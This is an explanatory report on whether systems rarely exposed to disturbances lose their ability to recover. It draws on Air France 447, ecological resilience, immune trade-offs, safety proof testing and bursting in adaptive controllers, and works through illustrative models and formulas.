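# Collapse caused by success: how systems that rarely meet disturbances can lose the ability to recover from new ones

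## What does the claim say, and what would count as an example?

Aircraft crews, pastures and neural networks are all sometimes pushed off their normal course. Engineers and managers try to make such disturbances rare, but researchers in several fields have suspected that a system that almost never has to recover may slowly lose the ability to do so. The loss would go unnoticed, because nothing tests that ability, until something unfamiliar happens and the system collapses. This report calls the idea "collapse caused by success", though no field appears to use that as a technical term.

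Air France flight 447 looks like an example. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when its airspeed probes were blocked, most likely by ice crystals. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and in under a minute the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The blocked probes made the speed displays wrong for at most 61 seconds, but the aircraft never recovered, and it hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

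The BEA noted that after initial training, an airline pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career. The industry's safety model was based on the assumption that pilots would keep the skill to handle one "despite the low levels of exposure".

### The chain

Spelled out, the claim has four links:

1. Exposure falls. The system meets disturbances less often, or in weaker or fewer forms.
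2. Recovery capacity falls with it, or the system becomes less sensitive to signs of trouble.
3. Disuse is the cause of that fall.
4. The system then responds too weakly to a novel disturbance, and would have done better had it kept what it lost.

In any field, a case counts as a full example only if there is evidence for every link in the causal chain. This standard is hard to meet because the links need different kinds of evidence. An incident log can show that exposure to disturbances fell. Showing that the capacity to recover fell requires measuring it before and after the quiet period, or comparing the system with a similar one that kept facing disturbances.

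It is harder to show that a lack of disturbances caused the decline. Pilots' skills might decline during a quiet period because the pilots got older or because airlines cut training budgets. The best evidence comes from an experiment that removes disturbances from some systems, keeps them in others and changes nothing else. To test recovery from new disturbances, the experimenter then has to expose both groups to one that neither has met, and find that the sheltered group does worse.

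A mathematical model can't establish whether disuse erodes a capacity if it assumes that it does. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who hand tasks over to AI, and it includes a term that makes skill decay when people don't use it. In the model, recovery takes 28 time units when the baseline capacity for relearning is 0.25, and 77.8 when it is 0.01. These results help show how bad things could get if disuse erodes skill. Measurements are needed to find out whether it does, and why an unused capacity would decay at all.

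### Terms

A disturbance is an event, such as a gust that tips a boat, that pushes a system away from its normal working state. Exposure is how often a system meets disturbances, how strong they are and how many forms they take. A pilot who practises the same engine failure every month gets frequent exposure with very little variety.

Resistance is how little a system changes when a disturbance hits it. Recovery is how far and how fast it gets back to normal afterwards. A system with low resistance can still recover well. For example, a gust tips a dinghy much further than a loaded barge, but the dinghy may be upright again in seconds. Recovery capacity is whatever in the system makes recovery possible. For the dinghy this might be a practised crew, and for other systems it might be defences, spare resources or well-set parameters.

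Sensitivity is how strongly a system reacts to evidence that something has changed. A thermostat that turns the heating on after a half-degree drop is more sensitive than one that needs a three-degree drop, even if both control the same boiler. Sensitivity belongs in the chain because a system with all its capacity intact can still fail by reacting too late.

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model trained to recognise animals in daytime photographs might be used on photographs taken at night. If its parameters stayed fixed after training, it has not lost any ability through disuse, even if it performs badly on the night photographs.

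Resistance and recovery both have numerical measures. Shade, Peter and colleagues (2012), in *Fundamentals of Microbial Community Resistance and Resilience*, set out a pair of formulas from ecology. Let $y_0$ be the normal value of some quantity, $y_L$ its value at time $t_L$, once the disturbance has had its effect, and $y_n$ its value at a later time $t_n$. Then

$$\text{resistance} = 1 - \frac{2|y_0 - y_L|}{y_0 + |y_0 - y_L|}$$

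$$\text{rate of recovery} = \left[\frac{2|y_0 - y_L|}{|y_0 - y_L| + |y_0 - y_n|} - 1\right] \div (t_n - t_L)$$

Suppose a bacterial population normally stands at 100, drops to 60 after a disturbance and is back up to 90 after ten days. Its resistance is 1 − 80/140, or about 0.43. Its rate of recovery is (80/50 − 1)/10, or 0.06 per day. The rate would have been 0.1 per day if the population had fully recovered in those ten days, and zero if it had not recovered.

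Now suppose the population never moves from 100. Resistance is a perfect 1, but the fraction in the recovery formula becomes zero divided by zero, because there is no displacement to recover from. A loss of recovery capacity could therefore go unseen in a well-protected system, because its ordinary performance record contains no information about recovery.

The terminology is inconsistent across fields. Shade and colleagues call the rate of recovery "resilience" and the inverse of resistance "sensitivity". In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling instead defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist. He defined stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, so a system that returns faster and fluctuates less is more stable.

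Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s, each time killing most of the mature balsam fir. The outbreaks spared spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise have crowded out. The forest therefore had low stability, because it fluctuated wildly, but high resilience, because it kept all its species.

Holling also argued that systems in uniform environments tend to fluctuate little and have low resilience. He drew on thirty years of survey data on Canadian forest insects. Populations in harsh, variable climates fluctuated widely but could absorb extremes, while populations in mild climates were steadier and coped worse with a chance extreme. This fits the chain, but because it is a comparison between regions, it can't show whether the insects in mild climates lost a capacity or never had it.

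### Why the disturbance has to be novel

A disturbance is novel if the system has not met its kind before. A gale twice as strong as last year's is a larger disturbance of a familiar kind. Novelty also depends on whose experience you consider. The aviation industry knew before 2009 that ice could block airspeed probes, and other crews had experienced it. But the two copilots of flight 447 had no in-flight training at high altitude in handling the loss of airspeed readings or in flying by hand.

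The crew had trained for stalls, but in simulator exercises at low altitude, around 10,000 feet. Trainees expected the stall warning and had prepared their response to it. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and the stall warning is much thinner. The simulator could also present a loss of airspeed readings as a simple mismatch between instruments, with no alarms. In the real failure, the crew received a stream of alarms and messages, none of which identified the problem. BEA concluded that rehearsing known scenarios, without the shock of a real failure, had not prepared the crew for this one.

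In an experiment, Landman (2018) compared pilots who had trained on unpredictable, varied simulator scenarios with pilots who had trained on predictable ones. The groups did not differ significantly on the control tests, but the pilots with varied training did better in unexpected situations. People can therefore complete many drills and still be poorly prepared for anything new.

A new disturbance also makes the last link harder to prove. Even a fully practiced system may fail to recover from one, so the failure alone is weak evidence that the system had lost any of its ability to recover.

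### Three look-alikes

Some collapses after a long calm are not caused by disuse. In the simplest case, the system never had the capacity it turned out to need, so it could not have lost it during the calm. The way to check is to look at what the system could do before the calm began.

Flight 447 is an uncertain example. The copilots had never been trained to fly manually at high altitude, so they could not have lost that skill through disuse. They had learned basic stall recovery, and that skill may have faded, but nobody had measured it over the years. The stall warning was also misleading. It cut out when measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so on at least two occasions it came back when the crew correctly lowered the nose. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss the stall warning as spurious. The Flight 447 crew clearly had little exposure to this kind of problem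 and responded poorly, but it is unproven that their skills had declined or that disuse was the cause. One accident also can't show whether people who supervise automation lose their skills in general.

The courts have since leaned towards the training explanation. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. According to Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court included inadequate pilot training among the known risks that the companies should have dealt with sooner. Airbus is appealing (Airbus, 2026). Inadequate training sounds more like a capacity the pilots never acquired than one they gradually lost.

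Theories of "robust yet fragile" systems mostly belong under this heading too. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that highly designed systems are both robust and hypersensitive. Newman and Girvan (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, describe the standard illustration, a model forest whose firebreaks suit the expected pattern of sparks. It gives very good yields until the sparks fall in a different pattern. The layout of the firebreaks creates this weakness from the start, without any part of the forest having to decay. Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, traces fragility to growing interconnection in systems such as power grids and financial markets, a cause that doesn't require disuse either.

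Accumulated load is a different problem from losing the capacity to recover through disuse. Danger builds up outside the recovery mechanism when someone suppresses the small events that used to release it, as when unburnt fuel piles up in a forest where crews put out every fire. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) describes how spraying against budworm had this effect. Insecticide kept trees alive in the 1950s and 1960s, and pulp mills expanded. Meanwhile, moderate infestation and half-protected foliage spread over larger areas, leaving the forest open to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. The forest's ability to regrow need not have changed. Load can be told from disuse by comparing recovery from disturbances of the same size, since a system under accumulated load recovers from these as well as it did before and is in danger only because the next disturbance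 will be bigger. Removing the load should also remove the danger, with no practice needed.

Wear can also weaken a system. In Lake Michigan, the trout catch stayed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and fell almost to nothing by the 1950s. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. The case has the long steady record, hidden weakening and new threat that the claim describes, but the trout had not been sheltered from disturbances. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* attributes their weakening to decades of heavy fishing, which tends to leave a population of younger fish that can collapse after a slight rise in deaths.

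The effect of exposure to disturbances can distinguish disuse from wear. Moderate exposure should help a system weakened by disuse, while a system worn down by exposure should benefit from rest. But rest can come too late, as with the fish populations described in the same paper, which kept declining after fishing eased. It is therefore safer to compare systems under different amounts of pressure before any of them collapses.

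### The nearest older version of the claim

Holling's 1996 chapter comes closest to describing the full chain, with an example from the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa. Deep-rooted grasses there could stand both grazing and drought, while leafier grasses grew more efficiently but suffered more in dry spells. Herds of wild grazers used to pass through in intense bursts, which set the leafy grasses back and gave the deep-rooted ones a temporary advantage. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, which gave the leafy grasses a constant advantage. The land became more productive for a while, until a drought came that it could no longer withstand and woody shrubs took over.

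This case fits the four links better than flight 447 does. The bursts stopped, and the grasses that protected against drought declined. The proposed cause is specific, namely that the bursts had kept those grasses in the mix. But the ranchers also introduced a new, persistent kind of grazing, so disuse was not the only change. These grasslands had also survived drought before, so the case is good evidence of a lost capacity but poor evidence about disturbances of a new kind.

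Holling drew a paradox from cases like this, that "seemingly successful control inevitably leads to collapse", and immediately offered a counterexample. Birds and mammals control their body temperature very tightly and tolerate a narrower range of internal temperatures than other animals (about 20 degrees Celsius, against 30 for cold-blooded animals in water and 40 for those on land), yet they flourish. These ranges too are a comparison between groups, so they can't show that disuse narrowed the range in birds and mammals. Holling's explanation was that five separate mechanisms regulate their temperature, each over a different but overlapping range, and that together they stay continually sensitive to changes inside the body. If he is right, "inevitably" is too strong, and whether control leads to collapse depends partly on how the system exercises it.

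## Why would a capacity decay when it is not used?

Disuse causes a capacity to decay only if use was maintaining it. A spare tyre perishes in the boot of a car because rubber ages, and it would age on the road too, so disuse isn't the cause. Holling thought that warm-blooded animals flourish under tight control because the mechanisms that regulate their temperature are always at work, but that doesn't explain why an idle mechanism would decay.

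An unused capacity could decay in at least four ways. Good control can deprive a controller of information. People or natural selection can remove an idle capacity because maintaining it uses resources. Untested parts can fail without anyone noticing. New learning can overwrite old learning.

### Good control hides information

A thermostat senses the temperature of the room, so a cold night affects it only once the room has cooled slightly. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), called such a device an error-controlled regulator and argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that it can never be perfect. When a disturbance changes the room temperature, the regulator detects the change and acts to cancel it. The better it does this, the less the temperature varies, but that variation is its only source of information about the disturbance.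 If the room stayed at exactly 20 degrees, the thermostat would never receive a signal to switch on the heating.

Ashby also explained that such regulators work well enough in practice because small errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones. A land animal, for example, can pass through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, so it has plenty of time to drink.

This limit on performance doesn't involve any decay. After a hundred mild days, a thermostat responds to a cold night just as it would have on the first day. The limit also isn't absolute. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the internal model principle, under which a controller can reliably cancel a class of disturbances in full only if it contains a working copy of whatever generates them. For a disturbance that jumps to a new level and stays there, the copy is an integrator, which adds up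 past errors and so keeps pushing back after the error is gone. For a steady oscillation, the copy is an oscillator. A controller with only an integrator could have a perfect record against jumps and still fail to cancel an oscillation. That failure wouldn't be decay, because the controller never had the part it needed.

Missing information matters more when a controller has to learn about the system it controls. Suppose a system in state $x$ moves to $ax + bu$ plus some noise, where $u$ is the controller's input. The controller starts without knowing $a$ or $b$. If it always applies $u = -0.5x$, the next state is $(a - 0.5b)x$ plus noise. This is $0.5x$ plus noise both when $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ and when $a = 1.25$ and $b = 1.5$, so the controller can't distinguish these two systems however much data it collects under this rule. Yet if the goal is to minimize the long-run average of $x^2 +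 2u^2$, the best rule is $u = -0.5x$ for the first system and about $u = -0.57x$ for the second.

The controller can tell the two apart only by doing something other than what currently looks best, which lowers its performance. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) shows that a policy can be much more informative than the optimal one only if it has substantial regret, which is how much worse it performs than a controller that knows the system from the start. This trade-off has exceptions. The paper cites a 1986 result by Gevers and Ljung that, for one type of control problem, running the best controller is also the best way to gather data.

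The hidden information may be useless. In *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) worked out when it matters for systems close to a known one. If all the nearby systems that look identical under the optimal controller also share that controller, there is no need to tell them apart, and the worst-case regret need only grow with the logarithm of the running time. Otherwise it grows with the square root. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

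These results concern how hard it is to learn, and they assume that the controlled system doesn't change. A controller that has already found the right settings could keep them. Good control can destroy a capacity only if something else also happens. The system might change in a way that doesn't show up in the data, or the controller's estimates might wander because the data no longer constrain them enough. Control engineers call this wandering parameter drift.

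### Upkeep is expensive

Maintaining a defence uses resources all the time, but the defence helps only when there is a disturbance. During a long calm, systems that have cut their defences therefore do better than those that have kept them.

*Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2015) models this trade-off for populations facing a pathogen that comes and goes, and looks for the defence that gives the fastest long-run growth. In the main example, an infection reduces an unprotected organism's growth by 3 units. The strongest defence reduces growth by 1 unit in every generation, whether or not the pathogen is present. The defence that takes least to maintain causes no loss when the pathogen is absent and a loss of 1.8 units when it appears.

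If the pathogen is present in nine generations out of ten, the average loss is 1 unit with the strong defence and 1.62 with the weaker one. If it is present in one generation out of ten, the average loss with the weaker defence falls to 0.18. For pathogens that come and go quickly, the best investment in standing defence therefore falls from the maximum to almost nothing as the threat gets rarer.

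Cutting an unused defence can be the right decision, given how often the threat has appeared so far. It becomes a mistake if the threat becomes more common or a different one arrives. Evolutionary biologists call the weakening of selection for a trait relaxed selection. It can let a defence disappear even if keeping it would have had no disadvantage.

But a system can reduce a defence without eliminating it. The smaller defence in the model still lowers the harm from an infection from 3 to 1.8. Mayer and colleagues compare it to the adaptive immune system of vertebrates, which keeps a small number of cells for each possible pathogen and multiplies them during an infection. An organisation could similarly keep a few experts who can train others, though this would work only if it could rebuild quickly enough.

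People can also cut safety margins too far because they misread a good record. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and argued that repeated success changes what decision-makers believe about the chance of future success. In their account, engineers and managers then keep fine-tuning the system, which lowers its real chance of success, until it fails seriously. This is an interpretation of one disaster, though, and safety margins could shrink while everyone's skills stayed intact.

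Protection can also hide how much capacity has gone. Heylighen (2014), in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, uses an extended version of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of its disturbances:

$$H(E) \geq H(D) - H(A) + H(A|D) - B$$

Each $H$ measures variety, for example in bits. $H(E)$ is the resulting variety in the things the system must protect, $H(D)$ is the variety of disturbances, and $H(A)$ is the variety of available actions. $H(A|D)$ is the uncertainty about which action suits which disturbance, and $B$ is passive buffering, such as thick fur.

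Suppose a system faces eight equally likely disturbances, which is 3 bits of variety, and has eight actions that match them perfectly. Without a buffer, the lower limit on $H(E)$ is 3 − 3 = 0. With a buffer that absorbs 2 bits, the system could lose six of its eight actions, leaving 1 bit, and the limit would still be 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. If the buffer then proved useless against a new set of eight disturbances, the limit would rise to 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The system could have lost the six actions long before then without any change in its recorded performance.

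### Untested parts fail unnoticed

A shutdown valve may stay open for years. If it has stuck, nothing looks different until someone needs to close it.

Safety engineers have a standard estimate of the risk that a part won't work when needed. If the part develops hidden faults at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and someone tests it every $T$ years and repairs any fault, the average probability of failure is about $\lambda T/2$. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses an illustrative valve with a fault rate of 0.016 per year. With a full test every four years, the valve fails 3.2% of the times it is needed. If operators also move it part of the way every three months, which detects some of the faults, the figure falls to 1.5%. Even if they did this every hour, the figure could not fall below 1.4%, because the partial test can't detect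 the remaining faults.

Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that such calculations often assume a part is "as good as new" after every test. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), however, allows for faults that scheduled tests miss and only a real demand reveals. A system that never faces a real demand would keep these faults indefinitely, even with a perfect maintenance record.

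A valve may corrode just as fast whether or not it is used, but using it reveals the fault, and someone then fixes it. With a skill, practice itself restores the ability. In both cases, fewer disturbances reduce the capacity to recover, but for the valve, an ordinary test can replace the disturbance.

Power grids contain equipment that operators need even less often. Black-start units are generators that can start without electricity from the grid, and operators use them to restore power after a blackout. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, some of these units failed during the restoration, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The expert panel's report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout itself to several causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. One lesson the trade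 publication Digital Substation draws from the report is that black-start tests should be mandatory every three years and after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. A unit that fails to start may have been idle for too long or may have had a fault from the beginning, and operators could tell which only from earlier test results.

### New learning overwrites old

Overwriting needs two things: the old situation stops occurring, and the system goes on learning from something else.

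A boat's autopilot might have a single adjustable setting that works best at 0.8 in storms and 0.2 in calm weather. Each calm day moves the setting a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.2. If it starts at 0.8, it will be at 0.41 after ten calm days and 0.23 after thirty. Every adjustment improves the boat's performance that day, and no storm comes to move the setting back towards 0.8.

The speed of this loss depends on how much the system learns in the meantime. If someone switches the autopilot off for thirty days, the setting stays at 0.8. The loss also depends on both kinds of weather sharing one setting. With a separate setting for storms, the autopilot could learn about calm weather without forgetting anything. In neural networks, machine-learning researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

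Some forgetting is useful, because old information goes out of date. *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (2018) found that a modeled immune system can predict infections almost as well as possible without a finely tuned rate of forgetting. A measured loss of memory therefore doesn't by itself show that a system has become worse at coping with future disturbances.

### A small model of decay

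The following model, made for this report, illustrates how much harm such decay could do. It is not a published result, and its numbers don't describe any real system.

Let $C$ be recovery capacity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between disturbances it decays at a rate $d$ per year, so after $T$ years a fraction $e^{-dT}$ of it remains. Each disturbance restores a share $g$ of whatever is missing, which raises capacity from $C$ to $C + g(1 - C)$. If disturbances come every $T$ years, capacity settles into a cycle in which it is the same just before every disturbance:

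$$C = e^{-dT}\,[C + g(1-C)]$$

Solving for $C$ gives

$$C = \frac{g\,e^{-dT}}{1-(1-g)\,e^{-dT}}$$

Now let the sizes of disturbances be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose the system fails whenever the size exceeds $C$. The chance of failure in each disturbance is then $1 - C$. With $g = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the results are:

| Years between disturbances | Capacity just before the next one | Failures per disturbance | Failures per year |
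|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The sheltered system on the bottom row has lost almost all its capacity and fails nearly every time a disturbance occurs. But it fails only about a fifth as often as the system that faces a disturbance every year.

This holds for any values of $d$ and $g$. As $T$ increases from zero, the chance of failure in each disturbance rises more and more slowly, so the failure rate, which is that chance divided by $T$, always falls as the interval gets longer. Decay alone therefore doesn't make protection do more harm than good.

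This is easy to miss because accident investigators study the disturbances that happened and have no evidence of those that never came. They would see a system that failed 97% of the time and might conclude that sheltering it was a mistake.

The same distinction matters for banking crises, where the trend has gone the other way. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) counted the days between the start of widespread bank failures and a system-wide guarantee for deposits. The guarantee took 816 days in the crisis of 1930–33, 18 in 2008 and two in 2023. Depositors lost about $1.3 billion in the 1930–33 crisis and nothing in 2023. But banking crises in advanced economies have been more common since 1973 than in the tightly regulated decades before. Ova notes that the product of frequency and damage is what matters, but has not calculated it.

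### When protection does more harm than good

The model's reassuring result depends on protection removing large and small disturbances alike. Suppose disturbances come once a year and protection stops only those smaller than 0.5. The larger half still get through, one every two years. Capacity just before each one is 0.69 instead of 0.83, and failures rise from 0.17 to 0.31 a year.

Protection removed only disturbances that the system could already handle, so it reduced practice without preventing any failures. In this version of the model, protection reduces failures only if it blocks all disturbances up to a size above 0.83, because only then does it block some that would have defeated even the well-practised system. An autopilot that flies in easy conditions and disconnects in difficult ones provides the harmful kind of protection, at least if flying in easy conditions was useful practice.

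Protection can also increase total harm if it makes each failure more damaging. Going from one disturbance a year to one every ten years cuts failures per year by a factor of 2.2, so total harm rises if each failure does more than 2.2 times as much damage. With one disturbance every 30 years, the threshold is 5.4. If damage per failure grew in proportion to the interval, it would be 10 times as high in the first case and 30 times as high in the second, well above both thresholds.

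Damage might grow for several reasons. For example, people might build more houses behind a flood wall that has held for decades. In a passage that Crutchfield quotes, the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead suggested more generally in the 1920s that the longer a society stays halted in an unchanging order, "the greater the crash of the dead society". The size of the crash is the right quantity to look at, but Whitehead gives no measurements of it.

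Lost capacity could also make failures worse. If damage equals the amount by which a disturbance exceeds capacity, rather than being the same for every failure, the average damage per disturbance is $(1-C)^2/2$. The average damage per year is then 0.015 with annual disturbances, 0.030 with one every ten years and 0.016 with one every thirty. The intermediate level of protection is the worst of the three because the system has lost most of its capacity but still faces disturbances fairly often.

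Safety engineers have found a similar peak in systems with a backup. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated a safety system with two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Faults stay hidden until a scheduled test or a real demand reveals them. Frequent demands usually reveal the first fault before the second channel fails too. When demands become rarer, the second channel has more time to fail before the first fault is found, and over some range the accident rate goes up.

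A simpler version of their model, without scheduled tests and with instant repairs, can be solved by hand. If each channel fails at a rate $\lambda$ and demands come at a rate $\delta$, the number of accidents per year is

$$\frac{2\lambda^2\delta}{(\delta+\lambda)(\delta+2\lambda)}$$

Suppose each channel develops a fault once every ten years on average. With ten demands a year, there is an accident about once every 500 years. With one demand a year, there is one every 66 years, and with one demand per decade, one every 30 years. The system gets safer again only when demands become much rarer. With one demand per century, there is an accident about once every 115 years.

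The peak occurs because the first fault does no harm by itself, so it may be found in time. In the full simulation, more frequent scheduled tests made the peak smaller, and with very frequent tests it seemed to disappear. Rare demands are therefore dangerous here mainly when nobody tests the system between them.

### What the model assumes

The most basic assumption is that idle capacity decays, so $d$ is greater than zero. Measurements of pilots' skills, or of defences in species that no longer meet their predators, can test this directly. For adaptive controllers, the test is whether a lack of disturbances is enough to make the parameters drift. For neural networks, $d$ should depend on the amount of new training, not the number of years, so freezing a network should stop the decay.

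The model also assumes that every disturbance restores some capacity, even one that causes a failure. That can't be true of an aircraft that crashes or a species that dies out. Nothing in the model wears out, so more frequent disturbances always mean more capacity. The overfished trout of Lake Michigan show that this doesn't always hold. Comparing populations or ecological communities under different amounts of pressure can show at what point more exposure stops helping.

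Another assumption is that disturbances don't get bigger the longer the system goes without one, as they do when load accumulates. Evidence on fires, floods and blackouts is relevant to this assumption.

Finally, the model uses one number for the capacity to recover from every kind of disturbance. The claim about collapse concerns new kinds, so it depends on how much practice with familiar disturbances helps with new ones. If it doesn't help at all, the system would have failed even without a quiet period. In Landman's experiment, pilots who had trained on varied scenarios handled surprises better, which suggests that some practice carries over in people. For financial institutions, Ova assumes that adapting to one class of shock also helps with new classes, and calls this the strongest empirical bet in the theory. Studies of ecological communities that meet a new kind of disturbance, and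 of neural networks that meet a new kind of data, can test whether practice carries over in those systems too.

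## What happens to an adaptive controller after it has cancelled its disturbances?

Unlike a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule, an adaptive controller changes its rule as it runs. It measures the gap between what the system did and what it should have done, and uses that error to adjust its own parameters. Engineers began developing such controllers for aircraft autopilots in the 1950s (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). Constant settings might have confined aircraft to a few of the many flying conditions they meet.

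Adaptive controllers are a good test of the claim because their recovery capacity is a set of numbers. An engineer who knows the system can calculate how quickly it would recover from a disturbance without waiting for one. Adaptive controllers also have a characteristic failure, called bursting, that looks a lot like collapse caused by success. The controller works almost perfectly for a long time, then the output suddenly swings back and forth before settling again.

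### Many controllers with the same perfect record

Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely known algorithms can burst. Annaswamy and Fradkov retell the simplest example. A system has one output, $y$, which changes at each step according to

$$y_{k+1} = a\,y_k + b\,u_k$$

where $u$ is the controller's input. The controller doesn't know $a$ or $b$. It applies $u_k = -\theta_1 y_k + \theta_2 y^*_{k+1}$, where $y^*$ is the target, and adjusts $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from the error.

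Let $a = 0.9$, $b = 1$ and the target be 1. The output then follows

$$y_{k+1} = (0.9 - \theta_1)\,y_k + \theta_2$$

The correct parameters are $\theta_1 = 0.9$ and $\theta_2 = 1$, which bring the output to 1 in a single step from any starting value. But once the output is at 1, every pair with $\theta_2 = 0.1 + \theta_1$ keeps it there. These pairs differ only in how the output responds to a disturbance. If something pushes the output away from 1, each step multiplies the deviation by $g = 0.9 - \theta_1$.

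| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $g$ | After a knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | The deviation is gone in one step |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | It falls below a tenth in 4 steps |
| 1.85 | 1.95 | −0.95 | It takes about 45 steps to fall to a tenth |
| 1.95 | 2.05 | −1.05 | It grows tenfold in about 47 steps |

The minus signs mean that the output lands alternately above and below the target.

Without knocks, all four controllers have the same perfect record, including the one that would turn a small knock into a runaway oscillation. Neural controllers can have this problem too, not just controllers with two parameters. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) explains that a neural controller can reach zero error while its weights are still wrong, and that the weights can then drift indefinitely while the error stays small.

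### What the data would have to contain

Ashby's argument that a good regulator removes its own source of information has an exact form here. Let $\phi_k$ be the pair of numbers $(-y_k,\ y_{k+1})$, from which the controller works out each correction. The data are persistently exciting if there is a window length $T$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+T} \phi_k \phi_k^{\mathsf T} \ \geq\ \alpha I$$

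where $I$ is the identity matrix. In words, every window of that length must contain at least a fixed amount of information about every possible combination of the parameters. For systems that run continuously, an integral replaces the sum. If the condition holds and there is no noise, the estimates converge to the true values.

When the output sits at 1, $\phi_k$ is $(-1, 1)$ at every step, and each term of the sum is

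$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix gives zero in the direction $(1, 1)$, so a million steps on target provide no information about the effect of raising $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by the same amount. The pairs $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ that keep the output at 1 lie on a line in this direction.

Now suppose the target repeats the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 and the output follows it. Any two consecutive steps then add up to $2I$, so the condition holds. A target that alternates between 1 and −1 moves more often but fails the condition, because it gives only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and leaves the direction $(1, -1)$ unexplored. Frequent exposure is therefore not enough to identify all the parameters if it lacks variety.

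Annaswamy and Fradkov stress, though, that an adaptive system can reach its target without learning the true parameters, and they consider this essential for controllers that must work safely while still learning. Without disturbances, the parameters in the example settle at constant values, so a well-tuned controller stays that way.

### A burst, step by step

Small disturbances move the parameters. Each correction is a multiple of $\phi_k$, so when the output is 1, the correction is in the direction $(-1, 1)$, perpendicular to the line of pairs that work. If a slight disturbance takes the output from 1 to 1.1, the next correction is in the direction $(-1, 1.1)$, which also shifts the parameters slightly along the line. Later corrections bring them back to the line, but nothing returns them to their earlier position on it.

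Many such shifts can carry $\theta_1$ from 0.9 towards 1.9 while the output stays close to target. At 1.9, $g$ is −1, and a deviation flips from one side of the target to the other without shrinking. Slightly above 1.9, the deviation grows and the output begins to swing, which is the burst.

The swings also end the burst. They make $\phi_k$ vary, so the data now contain information about the direction that was missing. The corrections move the parameters to a new pair that gives a stable response, the output returns to target, and another quiet period begins. So in these equations a burst restores capacity even though it is a failure, as the small model of decay in the previous section assumed.

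España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, worked out the whole cycle for a similar system with a single adjustable parameter and a constant disturbance $d$. Let $\psi$ be the error in that parameter. Each step multiplies a deviation by $-\psi$, so recovery is fastest at $\psi = 0$ and the system is unstable when $\psi$ is above 1. The explosion and the return to calm take only a few steps, but the drift before the next explosion can take a very long time.

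With a target of zero and a disturbance of 0.1, their equations imply that $\psi$ takes about 230 steps to drift from 0 to 1, while the output falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The output keeps getting closer to the target until the system reaches the edge of instability, so anyone who monitored only the error would conclude that the controller was improving. If the disturbance were half as large, the drift would take about 930 steps, and the controller would perform well for longer before its first burst.

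The same equations show why a burst works so well as a reset. When the output is $y$, the next correction changes the parameter error to

$$\frac{\psi + y\,d}{1 + y^2}$$

If $\psi$ has reached 1.2 and the output swings to 10, the output is a hundred times larger than the disturbance, so the disturbance hardly distorts the data. A single correction then reduces the error to about 0.02.

### How much excitation prevents a burst?

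A result from 1986 by Narendra and Annaswamy gives a sufficient condition for one class of adaptive systems. The controller tries to make the system copy a reference model, which is a description of the behaviour that the designer wants. All signals and parameters stay bounded if

$$\varepsilon_0 > k_0\, v_{\max}$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the largest size of the disturbance, and $\varepsilon_0$ measures how strongly the desired signal varies in its weakest direction. The constant $k_0$ depends on the reference model. In a system with one variable, it is 1 divided by the rate at which the reference model closes a gap. If that rate is 2 per second, $\varepsilon_0$ has to exceed half of $v_{\max}$. Annaswamy and Fradkov add that, conversely, for some disturbances there is a desired signal that makes a parameter drift without limit.

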